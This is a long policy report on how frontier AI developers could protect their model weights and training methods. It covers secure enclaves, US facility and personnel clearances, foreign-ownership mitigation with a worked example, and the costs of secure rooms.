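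The enclave needs its own code editors, chat programs, shared documents and experiment records, because a secret method passes through all of them. At ISL4, developers may not use AI coding assistants that send their work to an outside company. An internal assistant also needs limits, because one that has read all the company's code could suggest one team's secret technique to another.

At ISL4, researchers must also limit discussion of the most sensitive methods to soundproofed rooms. At ISL5, they may not discuss protected secrets outside approved areas, even in private, so a researcher who solves a problem at home can't phone a colleague about it. An enclave for secrets is therefore more like a secure campus than a secure data centre, and it would bring more of the staff losses that critics of classified training fear.

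The restrictions also have to continue after researchers leave, because they still remember the methods. From ISL2 on, the company reminds departing employees of their confidentiality agreements, which may deter them from describing a method to a new employer.

A researcher who leaves can still use much of what she knows without describing it. The study counts knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight's value. If she watched an approach fail for six months, she can save her next employer the same six months by not proposing it. A confidentiality agreement can hardly prevent this. Keeping her from working for competitors for a time might, but that isn't among the study's measures.

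### Whether such secrets can be kept

Military and intelligence units already keep technical secrets on air-gapped networks. A developer who worked on such a network in the Israeli military for about six years argued in an online discussion that people there mostly kept quiet because they understood why it was important, and that AI researchers could do the same. He admitted that the work was annoying and the secrecy imperfect. He also urged companies to start early, while they could still allow exceptions such as working from home and solve problems one at a time. A company that waits for an emergency would probably ban such exceptions.

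The example shows that programmers can work productively under these conditions, but AI companies face a harder problem. An AI researcher who leaves may have several competing offers, whereas a soldier usually can't take the same secrets to a rival army for a higher salary. Isolation is also harder to work under than it used to be because each commercial AI tool needs a separate installation inside the network, though AI companies can install their own models there.

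Sceptics consider protecting algorithmic secrets futile because researchers change jobs and publish their work. They have some historical support, since the transformer became public through a paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else finds them or something better replaces them. Confining hundreds of people to a secure facility to protect such a short-lived secret would be a waste.

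But a secret can be worth keeping even if it eventually leaks. If competitors would need a year to discover a method themselves, delaying a leak from the first week to the eleventh month preserves most of the owner's advantage. Companies can also delay publication. Staff turnover is the stronger objection because a company can't control when people leave, although compartments limit how much each person takes with them.

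The sceptics' argument therefore counts against guarding everything, but not against guarding a few recent methods that rivals are unlikely to find soon. A company could release each method from the enclave once competitors had caught up, so the restricted group didn't grow every year. Somebody would have to keep judging which methods were still worth protecting, and the study leaves that decision to the companies.

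## What US law requires before a company can hold classified information

Before a company can lawfully keep classified information, the government must approve the company, its managers, anyone who will read the information and the room where it is kept. A developer doesn't need permission to build a private enclave for its own weights and training methods. Most of the requirements for holding classified information are in the National Industrial Security Program rule, 32 CFR Part 117. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, applies the rule to most companies. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, DCSA oversees an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts.

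A company with no clearance would go through these steps:

1. A sponsor tells DCSA that the company needs access to classified information.
2. The company appoints security officials, and the government vets them and the top manager.
3. DCSA grants the facility clearance.
4. Employees who will read the material get personnel clearances, which the government can process at the same time.
5. If the company wants to keep material on its own premises, officials separately approve the room and any computers.

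### A sponsor with a classified need

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. The rule's section on companies, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires sponsorship by a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance. It also requires that access serve a legitimate need of the US or a foreign government. A developer's wish to protect itself from spies is not obviously such a need, so an agency would have to argue that the government benefits when the company sees the reports. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide for employers, lists the lack of an obvious need for classified access among DCSA's main reasons for rejecting sponsorships.

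The rule covers agreements as well as contracts, so a threat-sharing partnership under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 might qualify. An agency could also sponsor a limited clearance, which covers one narrowly defined agreement or circumstance and only that agency's information. The agency must explain why it wants the limit and accept the risk in writing. A limited clearance would suit a reading room that receives reports only from the NSA.

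The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate programme, with its own eligibility rules, for sharing classified information with companies that operate critical infrastructure. This programme may suit a reading room better than a route designed for defence contractors, but a developer would probably first have to persuade the department that AI models or data centres count as critical infrastructure.

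Developers that already sell to defence agencies should find a sponsor more easily. Outsiders can't easily tell which of them hold a facility clearance, because the rule bars companies from using one in advertising. Companies may still advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

### Clearing the managers

The rule's section on procedures, also in the eCFR, requires a company to name a senior manager, a facility security officer and someone to run a programme against insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these posts. Each official needs a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's clearance and must be a US citizen except in rare cases.

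The senior manager must "make decisions based on classified threat reporting" and may not delegate accountability for the facility. This duty concerns the protection of classified information, not model weights, but it guarantees that someone with authority may read the reports. A chief executive who has read a warning can order a disruptive change to the network even if the head of security can't explain the change to other staff.

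DCSA also looks at anyone with a majority stake or the power to influence the company's management, which at an AI developer could include founders and investors' representatives on the board. It either requires these people to get clearances or lets the board formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude them, the board must declare that they cannot adversely affect the company's classified work. This would be much harder to declare if the company were training its main model in a classified enclave than if it only had one reading room, because a director who votes on the research budget directly affects the training. A developer might have to put the enclave in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers, and foreign investors would complicate the arrangement further.

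The insider-threat programme must collect and report signs that an employee may be a danger. A cleared company must also tell the FBI in writing about possible espionage at any of its locations, so a developer that accepted a reading room would have to report suspected spying in its ordinary offices too. The company must report damaging information about cleared employees even after they leave. These reports could help the FBI connect espionage attempts against several developers, though some staff may be uncomfortable with them.

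### How long the approvals take

Once DCSA accepts a sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its ownership documents and forms, and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation. DCSA does not publish an average time for the whole process, and Jones quotes it as "unable to provide a timeline". In fiscal year 2025, DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances and had 247 cases pending. It returned about two-thirds of applications as incomplete, often because the company had not traced its ownership up to whoever ultimately controls it.

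DCSA aims to vet 90 per cent of companies within 14 days of receiving their documents and the rest within 30. This is a target, and it presumably leaves out the wait for the managers' own clearances, which takes much longer. The latest averages for employees in industry, which ClearanceJobs reported from a DCSA presentation, are:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
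| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Earlier in the year, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave totals of 227 and 156 days, but those covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The new figures cover all cases, so the difference doesn't show how much the process has slowed.

The slowest cases may matter most to AI companies. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, an official review of government vetting, puts the investigation for high-risk posts, including those that need Top Secret, at 60 days for the fastest 90 per cent. If that figure and the 97-day average described the same cases, the slowest tenth would take

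(97 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ 0.1 = 430 days

for the investigation alone. They do not quite match, since the council also counts government employees, so this is only a rough indication. But investigators usually need longer to check relatives and former addresses abroad, and many AI researchers have both. The backlog is also growing. It rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

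A developer that starts from nothing and wants a Top Secret reading room should therefore expect to wait at least nine months, with 45 days for paperwork and about eight months for its officials' clearances. It could take longer, because the company must wait for the slowest of the three clearances. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance in the meantime, but is not required to.

Hiring people who already hold clearances is quicker. Transferring a clearance to a new organisation within the Pentagon's system takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The former intelligence officers whom OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited could therefore be useful as the first staff to read classified material, if they left government recently. Jones says a manager whose clearance lapsed more than two years ago has to start again with a new questionnaire.

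### Reading elsewhere and storing on site

DCSA calls a company "non-possessing" if its staff read classified material only at other sites. About 5,000 of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities in the programme are non-possessing. Employees who read classified material at a government site follow the host's security rules.

This would be the cheapest lawful version of a reading room. A developer's head of security could visit a nearby government office or a shared centre like the one Hersman proposes. The company would save on construction, alarms and classified computers, but not on vetting. Under the rule, neither a contractor nor its employees may see classified information until the contractor has a facility clearance, so the company would still need a sponsor, cleared managers and an insider-threat programme, and would still face the nine-month wait.

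Remote supervision is a weakness of the access-only model. DCSA oversees many non-possessing companies through one national centre, which it began setting up in 2019. The GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and participants in every group complained that the centre had too few people and did too little to reduce risk. Their answers may have been biased, because the centre is a rival office within their own agency. The weakness is less serious for a reading room than for most contractors, because there are no documents at the company to inspect.

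To keep classified reports on site, a developer needs DCSA to approve its ability to protect them. If the reports contain SCI, an intelligence agency must also accredit the room as a SCIF. These approvals are enough if the reports are kept on paper in a safe. If staff read them on a screen, the company must also appoint a cleared manager for the computer system and document its defences, and a government official must authorise the system. DCSA may inspect without notice, and its inspectors may examine every area and container under the company's control. A developer that closely guards its training methods may object to this access more than to the cost of the room.

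Britain ties a company's clearance more closely to its premises. A British firm needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X status, to hold material marked SECRET or above at its own site, and it too must have a sponsor. If its staff only read such material on government premises, they need personal vetting, but the firm generally does not need the clearance. Vetting for SECRET material usually depends on several years' residence in Britain, not on citizenship, although departments can reserve posts for British nationals. A London laboratory could therefore admit some foreign researchers whom an American one would have to exclude. But it could not hold a US facility clearance, because only entities organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories are eligible.

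### What changes for an enclave

| | Reading at a shared site | Reading room at the company | Classified enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Required | Required | Required |
| Space to approve | None at the company | One room | Data halls, offices and every place where staff discuss the secrets |
| Computers to authorise | None at the company | None for paper, or a few terminals | The training cluster, its network and all connected workstations |
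| Staff to clear | Three officials and a few readers | The same, and somebody to run the room | Everyone with access, possibly hundreds |

All three designs need the same facility clearance, but an enclave needs far more space, computers and cleared staff. A terminal that displays reports can stay the same for years, whereas engineers who run a training cluster keep replacing failed chips and rewriting the software. Officials would have to decide which of those changes need fresh approval. If every change had to wait for a signature, training would often stop. An agency could instead authorise a process for making changes, much as the draft SL5 standard relies on tests and signed code, but someone in government would have to understand the cluster well enough to judge that process.

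DCSA might struggle to supply such people. In 2025 it had 479 industrial security staff nationwide, according to the GAO, and they supervised 5,500 classified computer systems. They found 815 security violations that year, including classified data spilled onto unclassified systems. Approval shows that a system met the rules when officials examined it, but contractors can still make mistakes afterwards.

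Clearing hundreds of people would also leave some of them waiting a long time. If 500 researchers applied together and the rough estimate above is right, the slowest 50 investigations would take an average of 14 months before anyone decided those cases. The company could let people in by groups as their clearances arrived, but it would then have to divide its research between those inside and those still outside.

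### How a company's own weights could become classified

A facility clearance does not make a developer's weights classified. A model that a company trained for itself ordinarily cannot be classified under Executive Order 13526, because the government did not commission it and does not own or control it. Contracts could change that in three ways.

An agency could pay the company to train a model for the government. Officials could then classify the weights if disclosure would damage national security.

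The company could also give an agency control over a model it had already trained. Under the order, control means the authority to regulate access to information, so an ordinary licence to use the model would probably not be enough. The company would have to let the agency decide who else may have the weights, and it would be unlikely to agree to that for a model it sells to the public. If officials classified weights that were also running on commercial servers, each of those servers would be an unapproved site.

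Finally, a model can retain government secrets from its training data. If the Pentagon goes ahead with plans to let companies train copies of their models on classified data, an intruder might extract some of that data from the new weights, so officials would have good reason to classify them. The original model would not contain the data and could remain an ordinary commercial product. This is the simplest legal route to classifying a model, but it would not protect the original, which is the copy spies currently want to steal.

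In each case, the details would be in the contracting agency's classification guidance, which tells the company's employees which information is classified and at what level. For a frontier model, the guidance would have to cover the finished weights, the partly trained versions saved during training, the training code and the results of experiments.

Classifying algorithmic secrets would cause the most trouble, because a developer uses many of the same methods in all its models. If the guidance classified one of these methods, engineers without clearances might already know it from their commercial work. A sensible contract would therefore classify only methods that a cleared team developed for the government. That would leave out most of the secrets that the RAND study recommends protecting, at least until a new law created a category like the one for nuclear secrets.

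### Citizenship and the Pentagon's complaint

Only US citizens, including naturalised citizens, can hold a personnel clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, notes that the citizenship requirement excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in America. It adds that the government's standards on past drug use may disqualify or deter others, particularly in Silicon Valley.

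The main exception comes from Executive Order 12968 (1995), which lets an agency with a compelling reason give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project. Investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life, and the person may see nothing more sensitive than the United States could release to their home country. A British researcher might therefore read some Secret reports, but a Chinese researcher would in practice get no access.

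A company can run a reading room under these rules because it needs only a few readers and can choose citizens. It has less choice about who works in an enclave, since the person who best understands a training method may be ineligible to enter.

The citizenship rule restricts who may see classified information but does not restrict whom a company may employ. Even so, the Pentagon complained in a court filing of 17 March 2026, quoted in Axios' *Pentagon: Anthropic's foreign workforce poses security risks* (2026), that Anthropic relies on many foreign staff, including many from China, to develop and maintain its models. The Pentagon was trying to get Anthropic's lawsuit against it dismissed, so the filing is one side's argument. The passage that Axios quotes gives no number and describes no theft.

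If the Pentagon is serious about this objection, it would apply to much of the American AI industry. Neither restricting classified briefings to citizens nor creating a private enclave that admits vetted foreigners would answer it, since officials might still refuse to rely on a model because of who built it.

### When the company and the government fall out

The lawsuit arose from a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company had worked on classified networks since June 2024 but wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after negotiations stalled, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems.

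Anthropic received two designations, under different laws. A federal court in California suspended one on 26 March, and an appeal followed within a week. Anthropic challenged the other directly in the appeals court in Washington, which scheduled argument for 19 May. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the situation as of 22 April, which later rulings may have changed. In it, the company argues that Hegseth punished it for its public statements and its stance in the negotiations, using a law that Congress wrote against saboteurs.

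Neither designation is a decision about a facility clearance, and some classified contact seems to have continued. Anthropic gave its classified briefing to House committee staff in April, during the dispute. But a supplier that loses its classified contracts may also lose the need that justified its clearance. Under the eCFR rule, DCSA may then end the clearance after consulting the agencies concerned, even if the company has broken no security rule.

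A company that lost its clearance would have to return its classified material to the government or dispose of it as instructed. A company with a reading room would give up some reports and lose access to new ones. In an enclave, the classified material could be the company's own model, so a developer that let the government classify its weights might later be unable to possess them lawfully. DCSA rarely revokes clearances for misconduct (Jones counts no revocations in fiscal year 2025), but a political dispute over contracts is a separate risk.

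The White House increased that risk in June 2026 when it told agencies, in Section 3(b) of NSPM-11, to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block or disable an AI system the military depends on. The order also covers subcontract work. Crowell & Moring listed it among the memorandum's main points for industry.

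Agencies may grant waivers of up to one year, and the memorandum names threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. A company out of favour could therefore keep its reading room if an agency head were willing to defend the decision to the White House every year. An enclave takes several years to build, so a renewable one-year waiver would be a poor basis for one. Before moving any weights into an enclave, a developer would want a contract that specifies who keeps them, and in what form, if the relationship ends.

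## How foreign ownership affects an AI company's clearance

A developer with a sponsor and suitable managers can still fail to get a facility clearance because of who owns or finances it. Officials call this problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It exists when foreign interests have enough power over a company to put classified information or contracts at risk. US law allows cleared companies to take foreign money, but if foreign interests have significant power over a company, it has to limit that power through a binding arrangement, known as FOCI mitigation.

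### What officials weigh

DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* defines the problem as a foreign interest's power, "whether or not exercised", to decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. A foreign investor that can veto the budget therefore counts even if it has never done so.

Section 117.11 of the contractor rule lists eight factors for officials to consider:

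- any record of spying on American companies or the US government
- any penalties for transferring technology without permission
- the company's record of obeying US laws and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see
- the source and size of the foreign interest, including whether it holds a majority
- security agreements between the United States and the foreign country
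- ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that gives foreigners influence over the company

Because sensitivity is on the list, the same shareholders could be acceptable for a company that reads a few Secret reports but unacceptable for one that stores Top Secret weights. The trade guide *FOCI and the SF-328* stresses that the rule depends on the degree of foreign influence, and that many cleared companies have foreign shareholders. It also warns that DCSA makes its own decision even when CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, has given its approval.

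### What form SF 328 asks

A company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328*, notes that companies have had to use this longer edition since 12 May 2025. The GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a further revision from February 2026. The 2025 edition has nine questions:

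| Question | Subject | What requires a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign shareholders | One holds 5 per cent or more of any class of stock |
| 2 | The company's holdings abroad | It owns 10 per cent or more of a foreign business |
| 3 | Foreign directors and managers | Any |
| 4 | Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Any, used or unused |
| 5 | Contracts and arrangements with foreigners | Any |
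| 6 | Debts and obligations to foreigners | Any |
| 7 | Foreign revenue | 5 per cent from one source, or 15 per cent from all together |
| 8 | Managers who also work for foreigners | Any |
| 9 | Other routes to foreign influence | Any |

Most large AI developers would have to answer "yes" several times. An office abroad usually means a foreign subsidiary, which requires a "yes" to question 2. Question 5 covers suppliers, resellers and visa sponsorships. A company that answers "yes" is not disqualified, but it has to supply documents and explain the relationship. Leaving something out is riskier than disclosing it, because knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime.

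The form asks about more than shares because there are other ways to gain power over a company. A foreign customer that provided a fifth of a developer's revenue could threaten to leave unless it got early access to a new model. A lender could take over shares that the company had pledged as security, or its loan agreement might let it run the business after a missed payment. The form asks about both possibilities. It also treats a loan from an American firm as foreign if a foreigner controls the firm.

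A board seat can matter more than a large shareholding, because a director with no shares can read the company's research plans, while a passive investor with 8 per cent may learn little beyond what the company publishes. According to ISI Defense's *What Every FSO and Executive Needs to Know About FOCI Compliance*, firms tied to hostile countries sometimes buy a stake below the reporting threshold and negotiate a board seat or access to intellectual property along with it. ISI Defense sells compliance services, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but question 4 covers this tactic whatever the size of the stake.

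The form also covers shares an investor could acquire later. Amazon, for example, holds Anthropic notes that it can convert into shares. It would own 14.7 per cent of the company after the stock market listing of November 2026, or 23.8 per cent if it converted all the notes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon is American, so its notes are not a FOCI problem in themselves. If a foreign company held the same notes, Anthropic would have to report both percentages.

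### The mitigation instruments, from lightest to heaviest

DCSA chooses among five instruments, mainly according to whether the foreign investor can put someone on the board and whether it controls the company.

A **board resolution** usually suffices when the foreign investor has no right to a board seat and too few votes to win one. The board adds no new members. Its existing directors formally identify the investor and its shares, and certify that the investor will have no access to classified information and no influence over classified work. The investor keeps its votes and dividends and gives up almost nothing, since it already had no right to see classified information. The company pays for legal work and an annual certification.

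A **security control agreement** is for a foreign investor that has a right to a board seat but does not control the company. The investor's representative may stay on the board but may not see classified information. The company adds at least one outside director, who must be a cleared US citizen with no previous ties to the company or the investor. DCSA must approve the appointment. The outside director and the board's other cleared members form a security committee. The company pays the outside director, keeps records of its contacts with the investor and reports to DCSA every year.

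A **special security agreement** applies when the foreign investor effectively owns or controls the company. The investor can have representatives on the board, but the outside directors must outnumber them, and cleared company officers also sit on the board. The investor keeps a say in ordinary business but can't direct classified work. The company must monitor its emails and calls with the investor, approve visits in advance, and get permission to share services such as payroll or computer support. It may also lose access to the most sensitive kinds of classified information.

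A **proxy agreement** also applies to a foreign-controlled company, usually one that needs more sensitive information than a special security agreement would readily allow. The owner gives its voting rights to cleared US citizens, typically three, who join the board and run the company independently. The owner still receives the profits, and the company needs the owner's consent for a few major steps, such as a merger, the sale of the business or a bankruptcy filing. The company must be able to survive without its owner, so it may need its own offices, computer systems and support staff.

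A **voting trust** works like a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. The company's running costs are about the same, but the owner may find a voting trust harder to accept because its name no longer appears on the shares.

Directors' fees are a minor expense for a frontier developer. At an invented rate of $150,000 a year each, three outside directors would cost $450,000 a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Separation from the owner costs far more when the owner supplies something the developer can't easily replace. A developer that trained on its foreign parent's chips, in its parent's data centres, could hardly claim independence under a proxy agreement until it found computing power elsewhere.

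None of these instruments fixes a problem with debt or revenue. The company might instead have to refinance a loan, remove a clause that gives the lender control, or find other customers so that it depends less on a foreign one.

### When foreign control limits access to the most sensitive secrets

A company under a special security agreement can normally work with Confidential and Secret information. For five categories, known as "proscribed information", it may first need a national interest determination, a formal finding that giving it the information serves, or at least does not harm, US national security. The categories are:

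- Top Secret information
- sensitive compartmented information (SCI)
- special access programmes, which have stricter rules than the normal ones for their level
- communications security material, such as the keys for government encryption devices
- Restricted Data about nuclear weapons

The agency that wants the company's work makes the finding, but it may need agreement from ODNI for SCI, the NSA for communications security and the Department of Energy for Restricted Data. A single contract could therefore need several approvals. Congress has exempted many companies whose owners are in close allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia. The exemption does not cover owners in Japan, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, which are home to some of the largest foreign investors in AI.

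A reading room could avoid this limit by receiving only Secret reports, but the most useful warnings about foreign spies may well be SCI. The room's sponsor could start with Secret material and ask for a determination later if the extra reports seemed worth the effort.

An enclave leaves a company with fewer options, because the company can't start with only the less secret part of a model. If officials classified the weights of a country's most capable model, they would probably choose Top Secret. An enclave spread over several buildings might also need the NSA's encryption devices and their keys, which are communications security material. In that case, the company couldn't operate the enclave as designed without a determination for both Top Secret information and communications security material.

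The limit on holding the most sensitive information applies only under a special security agreement, so a foreign-controlled developer could avoid it by accepting a proxy agreement or voting trust. The foreign owner would therefore have to choose between controlling the developer and letting it hold that information. This choice would not arise for a developer with only minority foreign investors.

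### Who owns the developers now

Anthropic's ownership is the easiest to examine because it filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its shares went on sale at $83 each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
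- Class N shares, mostly for business partners, normally carry no votes.
- Class T shares let a trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board.
- A single Class F share gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Class E shares let employees vote on a few limited matters.

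A foreign fund could therefore not elect a director against the founders' wishes, no matter how many Class A shares it bought. Officials would look more closely at the trustees and founders. If foreign citizens among them had the power to choose directors, Anthropic would have to answer "yes" to question 4 even if they owned no shares with economic value.

Amazon and Google, with 28.4 per cent between them, are the only significant shareholders the company has disclosed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Both hold Class N shares. Foreign investors have smaller stakes. In an announcement of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, GIC (2026), one of Singapore's state investment funds, named itself as a co-leader and listed these other investors:

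- Temasek, another state-owned Singaporean investor
- MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi
- Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean makers of memory chips

GIC has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion. The filing does not name holders of less than 5 per cent unless they are selling shares in the offering, so the exact size of these stakes is not public. Any special rights the investors may have negotiated are not public either, though such rights often end when a company lists its shares.

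Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports another foreign buyer, TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker. It was one of seven companies that together agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $20 billion of that, so TSMC Partners' portion must be less than $6 billion.

Even a small stake can reach the form's threshold, because question 1 applies to 5 per cent of any class of shares. Amazon's 14.7 per cent of Anthropic is 33.9 per cent of Class N, so that class makes up about 43 per cent of the company (14.7 ÷ 33.9). A foreign investor with 5 per cent of Class N would own about 2.2 per cent of Anthropic and have no votes, but the company would still have to report the stake. Such a stake would cost about $23 billion at the listing price, so TSMC Partners' stake is well below the threshold.

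The form also asks about investors from the same country whose holdings add up to 5 per cent, so Anthropic might have to count GIC and Temasek together. If the chipmakers supply the company, they could also appear under question 5, whatever the size of their stakes.

The public figures on revenue and debt leave more uncertainty. No customer provided more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the top five together provided about 25 per cent, so the largest provided at least about 5 per cent. If that customer is foreign, Anthropic may have to answer "yes" to question 7. Anthropic also reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Under question 6, it would have to disclose any part owed to a foreign company.

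OpenAI has a larger foreign shareholder in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which reported a stake of about 11 per cent at the end of 2025 and has since committed more money. SoftBank has no publicly known seat on OpenAI's board. MGX has also invested in OpenAI. xAI raised money from MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026. xAI's investors now own a share of a much larger company, and the full terms of their investments are not public.

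No FOCI mitigation agreement for Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI appears to be public, and neither does official confirmation that they hold facility clearances. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, comes closest to confirming one. It says that the government had consistently given Anthropic's staff the clearances they needed for classified work, and that these remained in place. It also says that Anthropic worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

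Staff normally can't use such clearances unless their employer has a facility clearance, so Anthropic probably has one. If so, DCSA has presumably reviewed Anthropic's foreign investors and either found no significant problem or accepted mitigation. SpaceX has launched spy satellites for years and probably has a facility clearance too, but a parent company's clearance does not automatically cover its subsidiaries.

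Foreign ownership can still become an issue for a company that was cleared before listing its shares. Cleared companies must report material changes in foreign ownership, and investors in a listed company can build up large stakes without its permission. Investors' disclosures to the stock market regulator would help the company spot these stakes.

### A worked example

Suppose an American developer called Larch AI has nine directors and one class of shares. A foreign government's investment fund owns 6 per cent and has no board seat. A foreign electronics company owns 12 per cent and has a contractual right to name one director, who is a foreign citizen. Americans own the other 82 per cent.

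Larch would answer "yes" to question 1 for both investors. It would also answer "yes" to question 3 because of the foreign director, and to question 4 because of the right to appoint him. The contracts with both investors count under question 5. If the electronics company bought more than 5 per cent of Larch's services, or had lent Larch money, Larch would have to report that too.

Officials would then consider how each investor could use its position. The fund is owned by a government, which is one of the eight factors, but it has little power over Larch. If it were the only foreign investor, a board resolution would probably be enough. The electronics company has a right to a board seat but is far from controlling Larch, so Larch would probably need a security control agreement, which could cover both investors.

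Larch might try to qualify for the lighter instrument by persuading the electronics company to give up its seat. Whether this would work depends on the voting method. Under cumulative voting, where shareholders can put all their votes behind one candidate, an investor is sure to elect one of *n* directors if it owns more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the shares. With nine directors the threshold is 10 per cent, so the electronics company could still elect a director with its 12 per cent, but the fund could not with its 6. If each seat were filled by a separate majority vote, neither could elect anyone alone.

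| Design | Likely instrument for Larch | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at a shared site | Security control agreement | An outside director and yearly reports for the sake of a few readers |
| Reading room at the company | Security control agreement | Keeping the foreign director away from the reports and discussions of them |
| Classified enclave | Security control agreement with stricter terms, or changes to the investors' rights | The foreign director's normal work concerns the classified model |
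| Private high-security enclave | None for a clearance | The company must set its own limits on investors |

With a reading room, the foreign director can still attend almost every board meeting, leaving only for the occasional discussion of a classified warning. Larch could also ask its sponsor to start with Secret reports, which would lower the stakes of the officials' decision.

An enclave for Larch's main model would change his job much more. The board decides how much to spend on training, when to release a model and whether it is safe, and the papers for each decision might contain classified details. If he had to leave the room for all these decisions, the electronics company would keep its seat but have little of the influence it paid for. It might agree to name a cleared American instead, though officials would want to know whether the replacement took instructions from the company.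 Officials could also limit what the fund learned about the model through its investment contract. If neither investor accepted such terms, Larch might have to buy back some of their shares or do without the clearance.

This outcome depends on DCSA's judgement, which might be stricter if the fund's government had a record of spying on American companies, or more relaxed if both investors came from a close ally. If the electronics company later bought 55 per cent, Larch would need a special security agreement or a stricter arrangement, and a Top Secret enclave might require a national interest determination.

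A private enclave avoids this review because nothing in it is classified, but companies that sell to the military may eventually face the review anyway. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending FOCI checks to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, according to DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026). The proposal exempts commercial products and services, so Larch could probably still sell the Pentagon ordinary access to its model without the checks, but a version built specially for the military might not qualify.

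### Putting the classified work in a subsidiary

A company can also create an American subsidiary for its classified work and seek a clearance only for that subsidiary. The parent formally agrees to stay out of the classified work, and the subsidiary has its own cleared managers and, if necessary, outside directors. Foreign defence companies have long used this structure. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, for example, runs its American business through a subsidiary under a special security agreement.

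For a reading room, Larch's subsidiary might have five employees. They would read the reports, work with the agency on tear lines and send the resulting advice to the parent's engineers. The foreign director could stay on the parent's board and take full part in its meetings. If the subsidiary lost its clearance, Larch would lose access to the reports but could keep training and selling its models.

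The main weakness is that the five employees might lack the authority to act on what they read, and Larch's chief executive can't read the warning if the parent has stayed out of classified work. The parent could agree in advance to carry out the subsidiary's urgent security instructions, but DCSA would need to be satisfied that the agreement didn't give the parent a way to influence the subsidiary.

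An enclave for the main weights doesn't fit this structure nearly as well. Larch would have to transfer its most valuable asset to a subsidiary whose work Larch's board could not examine. The researchers who build the next model would also have to move to the subsidiary or stop working on that model. To sell the model, Larch would need the subsidiary to send the weights back out, and officials could forbid that once the weights were classified. If enough staff and assets moved, the subsidiary would become the actual AI developer, and the parent would do little besides own shares in it and handle sales.

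A subsidiary makes more sense for an enclave that holds a separate government model. Anthropic's complaint describes a version of Claude that the company adapted for classified networks. A cleared subsidiary could maintain a model like that, add classified data and keep the resulting weights while the parent continued developing the original, but this would not make the original weights any safer.

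## What each design costs and who pays

A reading room is a negligible expense for a frontier developer. An enclave would probably cost billions of dollars, and the largest part may be lost research time, which construction budgets don't include. The evidence for the reading room estimate is much better, because officials and builders have priced hundreds of ordinary secure rooms, while nobody has yet built an enclave for frontier training.

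### Building a secure room

The most detailed official figures come from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance*, a 2012 worksheet for planning military buildings, which expired in 2014. To estimate the extra cost of turning ordinary space into a SCIF, a planner multiplies the price per square foot of an ordinary office building by factors for the size of the SCIF, the threat, radio shielding and the location.

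The Corps gives the example of an unshielded SCIF of 7,500 square feet inside an American headquarters, where ordinary office space costs $252 per square foot. The factors for secure construction add up to 0.8, which adds $202 per square foot. Those for security staff during the building work add up to 0.9, or another $227 per square foot. The security staff therefore cost more than the secure construction itself, and the two together add $3.2 million to the project.

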